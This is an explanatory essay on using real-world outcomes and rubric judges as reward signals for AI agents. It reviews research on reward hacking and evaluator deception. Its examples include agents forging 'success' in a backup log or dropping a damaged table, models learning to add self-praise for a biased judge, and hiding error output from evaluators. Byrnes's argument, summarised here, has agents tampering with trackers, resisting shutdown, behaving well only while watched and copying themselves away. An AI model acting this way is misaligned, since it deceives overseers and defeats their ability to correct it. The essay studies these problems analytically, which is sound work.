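# Real-world outcomes as a reward signal for AI agents: how they are used, gamed and misread

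## Outcome feedback, rubrics and partly observed environments

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. It reads a task, runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result, and continues until it ends the attempt or runs out of time. Developers score these attempts both to train agents and to compare finished ones, so training and comparison depend heavily on where the score comes from.

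For tasks with no single right answer, the reward usually comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that people or a model wrote for scoring the agent's output. The scorer is often another language model, called a judge. With outcome feedback, the score instead comes from what happened in the environment after the agent acted, such as how much disk space was freed, whether a program ran, or whether a prediction matched a later measurement. Any procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded is called a verifier.

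Outcomes are an attractive reward signal because a well-written account of a repair can sway a judge without fixing the machine. But a measurement of the machine covers only part of its condition, and sometimes the agent can alter the recorded result.

### A backup that may or may not work

Suppose a company's nightly database backup has been failing, and somebody tells an agent to repair it. The agent looks around the server, changes a few things, runs the backup job and reports that it has fixed the problem. The log now ends with "success". But the company needs to know whether it could restore its data from that backup file after a disk failure, and the log doesn't show that.

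System administrators have long known about this gap. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in its handbook on running large services, argues that people want restores rather than backups, and that the only way to know a restore works is to do one. On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted about 300 GB from the live database. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the team looked for the nightly backups and found an empty storage bucket. The backup program had stopped with an error because it was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6. The server sent emails about the failures, but the receiving mail server rejected them. Nobody was responsible for testing the restore procedure, so it wasn't tested regularly.

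The recovery from Gmail's loss of user data in February 2011 went better. Google had rehearsed large restores many times by then, could estimate how long this one would take, and recovered more than 99% of the data within that time.

### How an agent learns from a score

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action. It assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything the agent has seen so far. A reward is a number that reflects how useful an action or a whole attempt was, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to increase the expected return.

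REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms for this, makes actions that led to high reward more probable and actions that led to low reward less probable, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. It gives each attempt a weight, R − b, where R is the attempt's reward and b is a baseline, typically an estimate of the reward the agent would have received anyway. The model becomes more likely to repeat an attempt if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative.

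In a hypothetical case, a damaged table in the database makes the backup program stop. The agent makes eight attempts to fix the problem, each on a fresh copy of the server. In three, it repairs the table. In one, it removes the table from the backup list, so the job finishes without an error. In another, it types "success" at the end of the log. The other three attempts achieve nothing, and the log still ends in an error.

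If the reward is 1 whenever the log ends in "success", five of the eight attempts receive it. With the average, 0.625, as the baseline, each of those five gets a weight of +0.375 and each failure gets −0.625, so the two bogus repairs are reinforced as strongly as the real ones. If the same algorithm is run on the same attempts, but the reward comes from restoring the backup and comparing every table with the original, the average drops to 0.375. The real repairs then get +0.625, and all other attempts, including the bogus repairs, get −0.375.

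Supervised fine-tuning is simpler and trains a model to reproduce example responses. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard form, in which people write the examples, and note that it is hard to get enough good ones. In a variant, the developer runs the agent many times, keeps the attempts that the verifier passes, and trains the model on them. This method discards failed attempts rather than penalizing them. In the backup example, a filter based on the log would keep five attempts, two of which would teach the agent to fake a repair.

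Rewards can also arrive either once at the end of a task or after each step. In *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) find that a single final reward tends to make training more stable but gives little help on long tasks, where it is hard to tell which step contributed. Step rewards address that problem, but in one experiment they review, naively adding them to the final reward taught the model to repeat trivial steps that scored well. An agent rewarded for every diagnostic command could likewise learn to keep running diagnostics.

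### Three ways to score the repair

| Scorer | What it reads | Cost and time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge with a rubric | The agent's commands and its closing report | Writing the rubric, then at least one model call per attempt; seconds or minutes | The backup file, and anything else outside the transcript |
| A script that reads the log | The last line of the log | A few lines of code; a fraction of a second | Missing tables, corrupt data, a forged entry |
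| An actual restore | A database rebuilt from the backup file | A spare machine and disk space per attempt; minutes to many hours | How the agent got there, damage elsewhere on the server, next week's backups |

A rubric for this task might include "found the cause of the failure", "did not suppress errors" and "told the user what it changed". A judge that reads the commands could well notice an agent typing "success" into a log file, which the log script could never do. Huang and colleagues place checklist rubrics between a bare right-or-wrong signal and a broad ranking of preferences. They also warn that a judge's biases carry over into training, and that agents learn to exploit loopholes in the model that scores them. Researchers have begun to measure this exploitation.

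A restore takes far longer than either. Google gives rough orders of magnitude for one scenario: seconds to copy a transaction to a second database, perhaps 40 minutes to export a snapshot, hours for a full backup of the file system, and probably as long again to restore it. When GitLab recovered its data from a copy on a test system, moving the files took around 18 hours because the disks were slow. Reinforcement learning would repeat the restore for every attempt, which can rule the method out: at three hours per restore, 10,000 attempts would need 30,000 machine-hours for scoring alone. A developer would more likely train on a small database that restores in a minute and hope that the skill carries over to a large one.

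This makes the backup hard to place in a common way of sorting tasks. Huang and colleagues contrast mathematics and programming, where checking is objective and takes little effort, with fields such as creative writing, policy-making and healthcare, where it is subjective, needs experts or takes a long time. Restoring a backup is about as objective a check as a software test, but it is slow.

It also measures only what somebody decides to compare. If the test only checks that the restored database starts up, the attempt that dropped the damaged table passes. Google's checklist includes whether the backup is complete or empty, whether there are enough machines to run the recovery, whether the recovery finishes in reasonable time, and whether it depends on outside resources that may be unavailable. More checking is not always better, though. In Google's experience, very strict automatic data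 checks fail on legitimate changes until engineers give up on them, while loose ones let corruption through. A pass also goes out of date, since parts of the recovery process can break soon afterwards.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and tampering

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. The gold reward is the best available measure of what people wanted and is used to check the proxy, though it can also have flaws. In the example, the log line can serve as the proxy and a full restore, with every table compared, as the gold reward. Over the eight attempts, the proxy averages 0.625 and the gold reward 0.375, and the two bogus repairs account for the whole difference.

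Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing what people wanted. Dropping the damaged table is an example. The backup program ran, finished and wrote an accurate log entry, but the job it completed was not the one people had asked for. Tampering is reward hacking in which the agent alters the measurement, the scorer or the data they read, such as by typing "success" into the log. Neither definition requires bad intent. An agent might drop the table because that looked like a sensible workaround.

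The difference affects how to fix the scoring. A better measurement, such as a count of the restored tables, catches the dropped table but may not stop an agent that tampers. With enough access to the server, the agent could edit the restore script, change the reference counts, or leave a copy of the live database where the script expects the backup. Even an actual restore would then return a false pass. The remedy is to control access, for instance by running the restore on a machine the agent cannot reach.

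### What the agent sees and what the evaluator sees

Researchers usually model this kind of task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has five main parts:

- States, s: everything that is true of the environment at a given moment. Here that means the database, the backup files, the settings and the log.
- Actions, a: what the agent can do, such as run a command or send a message.
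- Transitions, P(s′ | s, a): the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this depends on the present state and action, with no need for the earlier history.
- Observations, o, with probability O(o | s): what the agent gets to see when the environment is in state s.
- Reward, R(s, a): the score for taking action a in state s.

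The policy gives the probability of each action based on the observations and actions so far. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually discounting later rewards slightly. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, an agent shops on a simulated website. It observes the current page and the instruction, and its actions are text commands, such as searching or clicking the buy button. Ordinary chatbot training is a minimal case of this setup. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score.

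In the backup problem, the log shows "success" whether the backup file is good or worthless. Any score that depends only on the log must therefore be the same in both states, however cleverly the log is read. Someone has to make another observation to tell the two states apart.

The five parts include what the agent observes but not what the evaluator observes. They define the reward on the true state, as though the evaluator could see everything. Real evaluators also work from observations, which may differ from the agent's, so partial observability can affect the agent, the evaluator or both.

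Agents make mistakes when they cannot see the true state of their environment. In *PABU* (2026), the agent sees neither the true state nor the reward while it works, so it keeps a belief, which is an estimate of the state based on its past actions and observations. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) adds that the agent cannot see its own progress either, and typically receives a single reward at the end. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) distinguishes two errors that appeared when simulated robots received noisy observations instead of true states: misidentifying the state and misidentifying the task. By analogy, an agent may mistake a corrupt backup for a good one, or conclude that its task is to remove the error message. The reward it receives during training may also be corrupted. Making more observations helps, and the agent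 can do this by running a test restore itself. After training, when nobody is scoring the backup, it will need to run such a test to know whether the backup works.

An evaluator who sees only part of the environment's state can reward the wrong behavior. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) isolate this problem by letting the agent see the full state while the human evaluator sees only part of it. In their example, an agent installing graphics drivers hits an error. It can redirect the error messages so that the system discards them. The human then sees clean output, assumes that the installation went well, and prefers that attempt.

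Lang and colleagues model the evaluator as holding a belief about what happened and scoring each attempt by its expected return under that belief. Suppose a restorable backup is worth 1 and a worthless one 0, and an evaluator who sees "success" is 90% confident that the backup is restorable. The apparent return is then 0.9 whether or not the backup works, which is 0.9 too high for a worthless backup and 0.1 too low for a restorable one. Training on these scores raises the apparent return, which the agent can achieve by repairing backups or by producing clean logs. Lang and colleagues call behavior that looks better than it is deceptive inflation. They call giving up real value to look good overjustification, as when an agent spends hours on a report that adds nothing to the repair.

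Letting the agent observe more of its environment does not fix this second kind of failure and may make it worse, since an agent that knows what the evaluator cannot see can more easily exploit it. When neither can see a failure, it can go unnoticed until someone needs the data. This was effectively the situation at GitLab, where neither the backup job nor the engineers could see that backups were failing.

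Three questions apply to any outcome signal: what exactly it measures, who can alter it (including the agent), and what it leaves unobserved. The script that reads the log measures the last line of a text file. Anyone who can write to that file can alter the result, and the script does not check the backup itself.

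## The case for replacing rubrics with outcomes, and the main objection

Like the script that reads the log, a rubric score measures something narrower than the repair. It is one model's rating of text that the agent wrote. Experiments from 2026 show how far a model can raise such a score without giving better answers, which is part of the argument for rewarding outcomes instead. But rubrics have also had successes, and rewarding outcomes creates its own problem.

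### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a version of the method developed at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. A language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight w. During training a judge marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not met (s = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

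R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

In one variant, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65.

The training algorithm is usually GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same question. For each answer, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's own reward, as in the R − b calculation in the backup example, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

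### Why training finds the judge's biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score J as a sum of three parts:

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the answer's true quality, B is the judge's bias (extra credit for things like length or flattery), and ε is random noise. In their definition, reward hacking means average B rises during training while average r_true stays flat or falls.

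The comparison within a group shows why the bias matters so much. For answer i, and with bars for group averages, the algorithm works from

J_i − J̄ = (r_i − r̄) + (B_i − B̄) + (ε_i − ε̄)

The noise favors no particular kind of answer, so it slows learning but averages out over many groups. A bias that benefits every answer equally also cancels out. Differences in quality still affect the reward, but so does any bias that depends on how an answer is written, and the model can learn to write in the way that bias favors.

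Suppose eight answers all have a true quality of 0.4, and two of them include a sentence praising the answer, for which the judge adds 0.5. The average score is 0.525, so before scaling, the two self-praising answers get +0.375 and the other six get −0.125. Since the answers are equally good, the update reinforces only self-praise, and it keeps doing so until all the answers include it.

In ordinary training nobody can observe the three parts separately, so Wang and colleagues deliberately added a bias to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, and used a larger model as two judges. One scored each answer against its rubric, and the other added 0.5 to the score if the answer contained one chosen feature. The features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The researchers tested each one on a dataset of instruction-following tasks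 and on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the other two it produced the rewarded feature too rarely to learn about the bonus. On the instruction-following tasks, hacking began at step 116 for the favored words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. The more often a feature had appeared in good answers early in training, the sooner the model exploited it. A bias that overlaps with quality in this way is presumably also harder to notice.

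The damage appeared on benchmarks that matched the training tasks:

| Reward used in training | Instruction-following benchmark | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Judge with no planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Judge that favors certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Judge that favors self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The damage did not show up on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares answers in pairs. The self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the original model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model doing the comparison also favors self-praise.

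The experiment has two limitations. The bonus of 0.5 is large, since an answer counted as successful once its clean score passed 0.5. And the "clean" judge, used as a proxy for true quality, is a language model with its own biases.

### What a stronger judge reveals

Other researchers have used ordinary judges with no planted bias and checked them against better ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. They compared the training judges with a reference panel of three frontier models from different companies, none of them used in training. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that served as the judge in some runs, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge in other runs, agreed on 92% in both fields.

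Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the newly credited improvement was not real. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

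On HealthBench, used as a separate check, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In about a third of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In another third, it credited something the answer only implied. In the rest, it gave credit for the right topic or a related idea when the criterion required a specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to reduce the number of loopholes but not change their types.

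In a similar experiment, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Rubric Dropout*) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a hard set of medical questions outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini's score was the proxy reward and Sonnet's was the gold reward. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then began to fall, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

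The direction of the curves matters more here than the distance between them. A fixed bias in either judge, such as the expensive one being stricter, would shift that judge's whole curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the expensive judge's errors could change as the model changes, so they also looked at the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like.

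Their remedy is to leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no single trick always works. This helped only partly. On the science questions, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when they dropped about half of the criteria, compared with 21.5 points when they dropped none.

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers are under the model when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. It tracked the panel's scores closely in all four runs. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, while the judge's scores kept rising.

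### When the rubric itself is wrong

A perfect judge would still apply whatever rubric it received. Mahmoud and colleagues found that evaluators who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger judge, while evaluators who saw no rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria on which it improved reward an answer for including something. A longer answer with more claims meets more of these criteria, and unless another criterion penalizes errors and padding, the extra claims don't lower the score. The evidence for this explanation is correlational.

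*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics written by language models, using questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One task was to give a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no prevention trials and only very weak evidence for hospital patients. The rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no probability of benefit. An answer written to exploit the rubric gave 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that nobody could derive such a number from the documents scored 36.

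Across 150 such tasks, rubrics written by eleven models failed in this way between 8% and 26% of the time. These rates depend heavily on the checker. When Qin and colleagues kept one model's rubrics, answers and scores fixed on a harder set of 45 tasks, three different checkers gave failure rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. Rubrics that followed the benchmark's own statement of what the evidence allowed were never exploited on those 45 tasks. The fault therefore seems to lie in how models write rubrics, and careful writing can fix much of it.

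### What rubrics do well

People use rubrics because they work better than the alternatives for many tasks. Gunjal and colleagues compared training with rubrics to training with a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. Rubrics gave scores up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench figure is somewhat suspect because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. The GPQA result is smaller but more convincing because multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

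The strongest claims for rubrics come from Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data and so has an interest in the result. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 tasks with expert rubrics. The share of criteria it met on held-out tasks rose by 15.5 percentage points, almost matching a model about 60 times its size without this training. It also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside benchmarks, though these use rubrics too. Training agents with expert rubrics in a simulated company, where they work through tools, raised scores on three outside agent benchmarks by 4.5 to 7.4 points.

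The method includes testing each criterion before using it. The author grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the answer so that the verdict should change and checks that the judge's does. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation. The author had to specify that the rule meant repeated stressed consonants at the start of words.

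Mehta and colleagues also argue against purely mechanical checks. IFEval, a popular benchmark, uses programs to verify things like word counts and forbidden letters. These checks are exact, but a model can write nonsense and still pass. A check that measures the wrong thing exactly is no better than a biased judgment of quality, and may be worse.

Many tasks also have no outcome that a developer could measure in time to use it for training. Someone who asks for advice about a headache may never report back. A briefing on a research field may prove useful months later, or never, for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Without rubrics, developers would lose most of the training signal for these tasks.

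### Silver and Sutton's proposal

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the broadest case for outcomes. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that future agents should learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, over months or years, and that their rewards should come from those interactions.

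"Welcome to the Era of Experience" criticizes what it calls human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed action before anyone knows its consequences. Rubrics and a judge's overall ratings are both prejudgement in this sense. A grounded reward comes from the environment after the action. It might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity for a health assistant, or use exam results for a language tutor.

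People can still supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and says it was good is reporting a consequence, whereas an expert who approves the recipe is predicting one. Silver and Sutton therefore object only to human judgments made before the consequences are known.

Their main argument is that an agent trained on experts' ratings cannot discover strategies the experts overlook. If an expert underrates a strategy, training makes the agent less likely to use it, however well it would have worked. Such an agent can still become very good at what experts already value. They imagine an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events through spirits. Each later advance came from testing ideas against the world. Their modern example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working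 with a proof checker. The checker accepts any valid proof, even if no mathematician would have thought the approach promising.

The rubric experiments support this only indirectly, because none of them tests whether judges limit what an agent can discover. They mostly document judges that credit bad answers, while Silver and Sutton worry about judges that reject good ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did measure wrongly rejected criteria, at 6.8% in medicine and 4.4% in science for GPT-4o-mini, but they used other language models as the reference, and those models may miss the same ideas.

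Mathematics also differs from most real goals in having a checker that can decide whether an answer is correct. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an assistant that maximized one signal, such as steps walked, would not do what people want. They sketch a two-level scheme. At the lower level, the agent maximizes a reward built from environmental signals. At the upper level, user feedback adjusts which signals count and how much.

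They describe this in words and suggest a neural network for the reward. A simple version in symbols would be

r_φ = φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂ + … + φ_n x_n

where the x's are measurements, such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps, and the φ's are adjustable weights. The agent learns whatever behavior maximizes r_φ. The system then changes the weights in the direction that makes the user more satisfied with that behavior. If a user who asked to get fitter complains of exhaustion, the weight on steps might fall and the weight on sleep rise. A small amount of human feedback can thus direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

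The paper offers this as a sketch and reports no experiment with it. Both authors have since helped found companies around learning from experience. Silver started Ineffable Intelligence, as its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, and Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, according to Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

### Byrnes's objection

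Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way, but he thinks the plan for steering it would fail. His argument in Byrnes (2025), *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, is roughly as follows.

1. The reward depends on measurements. If it counts steps from a wearable tracker, an agent can raise it by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts sleep, drugging the user would work.
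2. Accurate measurements do not solve this. An agent could force the user to exercise all day, and every recorded step would be real.
3. People can interfere with these plans by switching the agent off or changing its goals. An agent that wants the reward therefore has a reason to stop them.
4. Today, developers deal with bad behavior by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, change the reward and try again. This works as long as the agent cannot anticipate the correction.
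5. A sufficiently capable planner can anticipate it, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might behave well while people are watching, gather resources and copy itself somewhere they cannot reach.

A more secure tracker would stop the paint shaker, which is tampering, but not the forced exercise.

An outcome score, like a judge's score, can be written as true quality plus bias plus noise. The outcome score's bias comes from what the instrument fails to measure, while the judge's comes from its tastes, but training acts on both in the same mathematical way. Flattery can't change a step counter's reading. However, an agent that acts in the world can tamper with the counter or influence the person wearing it, whereas a model that can only write text has to exploit its judge through words.

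User feedback at the upper level does not answer the objection, because the agent can also influence whether users report satisfaction. Silver and Sutton note that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's overall objective and the adjustable reward as a means to it. The agent would then succeed whenever the user reported being satisfied, even if it had persuaded, misled or frightened the user into doing so. Byrnes also doubts that adjusting the weights would help. If every available combination of signals gives a capable agent a dangerous incentive, no method of choosing among them will avoid the danger. He acknowledges that he may have misread the proposal, which is described only briefly.

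Byrnes bases this argument on how the algorithms work, without experiments, and it concerns agents whose behavior comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He expects these agents to be indifferent to people by default, but says this is not true of today's language models, which pick up much of their behavior from human writing. Current agents are language models with reinforcement learning on top, so his most pessimistic conclusion does not directly apply to them. The first step of his argument does apply, since researchers have already caught such agents altering their scorers.

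### Can people correct the reward in time?

Silver and Sutton already respond to this kind of objection in their paper. They argue that people can often correct a bad reward gradually, by trial and error. If an agent told to make paperclips starts to cause concern, the system can change the reward long before the agent has used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games them. They add that this approach does not guarantee perfect alignment.

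The answer assumes, first, that harm is visible to somebody whose feedback reaches the reward. The experiments with judges give some reason to doubt this. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the training score did not show the decline in the 360 steps after quality peaked, and the researchers knew about it only because they were using a second judge. Users are often in a worse position to notice harm. A student whose Spanish tutor drills old exam papers may be delighted with the results until they try to hold a conversation in Spanish.

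It also assumes that people can notice a harm, change the reward and retrain the agent before the harm becomes irreversible. That is easy with a tiring exercise plan but impossible with a deleted database that has no backup, because the harm is irreversible at once. Silver and Sutton point out that learning from the physical world takes time, as with drug trials, and suggest that this may slow AI progress. The same delay also slows the arrival of evidence that something has gone wrong.

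Byrnes's capable agent would undermine both assumptions by hiding the harm and acting before anyone could respond. Silver and Sutton hope instead that an agent will notice when it is distressing people and change its behavior. But hiding the harm would also reduce the distress the agent observes, which is a case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on the task. A coding agent that works in a disposable virtual machine can do little lasting damage, as long as it cannot escape. Developers can compare the machine with a saved copy within minutes, delete it and adjust the reward before the next run. They have no similar way to detect or reverse harm to a patient who has used a health assistant for a year, and a doctor may be the first to notice it.

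## Free disk space in an operating system as the only training signal

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent in disposable machines of this kind, using only the amount of disk space it freed as the training signal. No judge or rubric was used to assess its work. They claim in the abstract that this makes proxy optimization "impossible" and allows open-ended self-improvement. The agents did learn to free more space, but the larger claims are much harder to support.

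The idea comes from an earlier proposal by an overlapping team, *Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025). They wanted a number without an upper limit that an agent could influence but not game, such as the value of a trading account, a social media follower count, or storage space. Like Silver and Sutton, they worried that human graders would reject real discoveries. Disk space also provides a curriculum, because the task gets harder as the agent progresses. Empty space is easy to claim, but after that the agent has to deal with protected files, other partitions and other machines.

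### How a run becomes training data

A program generates a small network of containers, which are isolated software environments that behave like separate computers. Each one runs Linux and has folders, files, permissions and passwords meant to resemble those of a real system. The agent starts with access to one container and must work out how to reach the others. The networks share a general structure but differ in details.

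A run goes through five steps:

1. The system prompt tells the model its overall goal, which is to find and free up space for future backups.
2. The model reads what it learned in its most recent runs and writes code to find out something new about the system.
3. It lists strategies for gaining space.
4. It writes code to carry out one of them.
5. The harness, the program that runs the model's code and returns the results, records the change in available storage.

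If a script in step 2 or 4 fails, the model receives the error message and gets three attempts to correct the code. If all three attempts fail, a new run begins.

The selection rule is very simple. With ΔR for the change in available storage over a run,

S = 1 if ΔR > 0, and S = 0 otherwise.

Only runs with S = 1 go into the training data. Every response in a kept run gets the same credit. Dodgson and colleagues chose this partly so that the model would learn to debug over several steps.

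Suppose the agent finds a 12 GB cache of old software packages and decides to delete it. Its first script fails with "permission denied", but the corrected script works. The run yields four training examples: the exploration code, the list of strategies, the failed script and the corrected one. All four receive credit for 12 GB, so the model also learns to imitate the failed script.

The model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, the team collected 4,500 examples and added 500 from an old set of programming questions to limit forgetting. They then trained a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. They added each new LoRA to the original Qwen model, so earlier progress could carry over only through the data.

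### Why the filter is still a reward

Dodgson and colleagues say that ΔR is not a reward signal, only a direct consequence of running code under real constraints. But the filter turns that consequence into a reward, as Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove for this type of training. REINFORCE changes the model's weights in the direction

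g = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where N is the number of attempts, Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the direction that makes response yᵢ to prompt xᵢ more probable. If the reward is always 1 or 0, failed attempts drop out of the sum. With N₊ for the number of successes, this leaves

g = (N₊/N) × (the average of ∇log π over the successes).

Supervised fine-tuning on the successes updates the model in the same direction as REINFORCE with a baseline of zero (b = 0 in the formula R − b from the backup example). If 20 of 100 attempts succeed, the REINFORCE step is a fifth as long because it averages over all 100 attempts.

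The match is exact for a single step on fresh attempts. Dodgson and colleagues made three passes over data that came partly from earlier versions. Corrêa and colleagues extend their proof to such mixtures, in which older attempts enter with adjusted weights. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which builds on work by Qin and Springenberg, has a looser result that also covers data from another model. If π is the model in training and π_ref the model that produced the data, the expected reward satisfies

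E_ref[R · π/π_ref] ≥ E_ref[R · (1 + log(π/π_ref))]

because u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u. Making the kept successes more probable raises the right-hand side, which is a floor under the expected reward. The floor is close to the true value only while the two models remain similar.

This training optimizes a reward that is 1 whenever free disk space has grown, whether by one megabyte or 20 gigabytes.

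The team also tried three training methods that learn from failures or comparisons as well as successes, but found supervised fine-tuning the most stable. They suspect that the other methods reintroduce proxy optimization. The mathematics suggests a simpler explanation, which would apply whatever the reward measured. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), negative examples can make a model fail catastrophically, and removing them leaves an objective with an upper bound, which keeps training stable.

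### Three lineages over 13 versions

The team ran the process three times from the same Qwen model and named the lineages Terese, Miri and Katalin. Up to version 5 (v5), all three trained on everything they had collected. After that, Terese kept using all its data, Miri used only its three latest datasets, and Katalin used its three best. The team then tested each version in three batches of 100 runs that were not used for later training.

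The tables in the preprint label the main result "% space freed" but print values such as 0.031, next to an average gain of 5,211 MB. If 0.031 were a percentage, the containers would hold about 17 million MB. Read as a fraction, 3.1%, it implies about 168,000 MB. A later test on Windows gives 3.626%, with a percent sign, for an average gain of 6,117 MB, which implies almost the same total. The values must therefore be fractions. As percentages, with 95% confidence intervals, they are:

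| Lineage | v1 (untrained) | v2 | v5 | v10 | v13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese (all data) | 3.1 ± 1.4 | 10.9 ± 0.9 | 12.8 ± 2.8 | 17.1 ± 6.4 | 16.6 ± 0.9 |
| Miri (last three datasets) | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.8 ± 1.2 | 6.2 ± 2.0 | 8.8 ± 2.0 | 9.0 ± 1.9 |
| Katalin (best three datasets) | 4.3 ± 0.4 | 4.6 ± 3.2 | 8.9 ± 1.2 | 11.6 ± 2.7 | 5.7 ± 1.3 |

Terese's improvement is much larger than its intervals, and more than half of it came from the first round of fine-tuning. Miri's is smaller but also looks real. Katalin peaked at v10 and later lost most of its gain.

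The comparison between the three training rules is much weaker, because each rule had only one lineage. At v5, before the rules diverged, Terese already freed twice as much space as Miri. Terese's first dataset, which came from the same untrained model as Miri's, raised its score from 3.1% to 10.9%, while Miri's had no effect. The intervals in the table include only the variation in one trained model's score between test batches, not the much larger variation between training runs, so the difference at v13 is weak evidence about which rule is better.

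Dodgson and colleagues nevertheless call Miri the breakthrough and write that it supports indefinite improvement with limited memory. They say Miri v13 achieved more than half of Terese v13's performance with a quarter of the data. But Terese v2 freed more space than Miri v13 after training on 5,000 examples, about a third as many. Miri also hardly changed over its last six versions in these tests, from 8.7% at v8 to 9.0% at v13. The difference in data is uncertain too. Terese v13 nominally had 60,000 examples, but the training settings in the appendix include a maximum of 17,000. If that limit applied, Terese v13 had only slightly more data than Miri v13.

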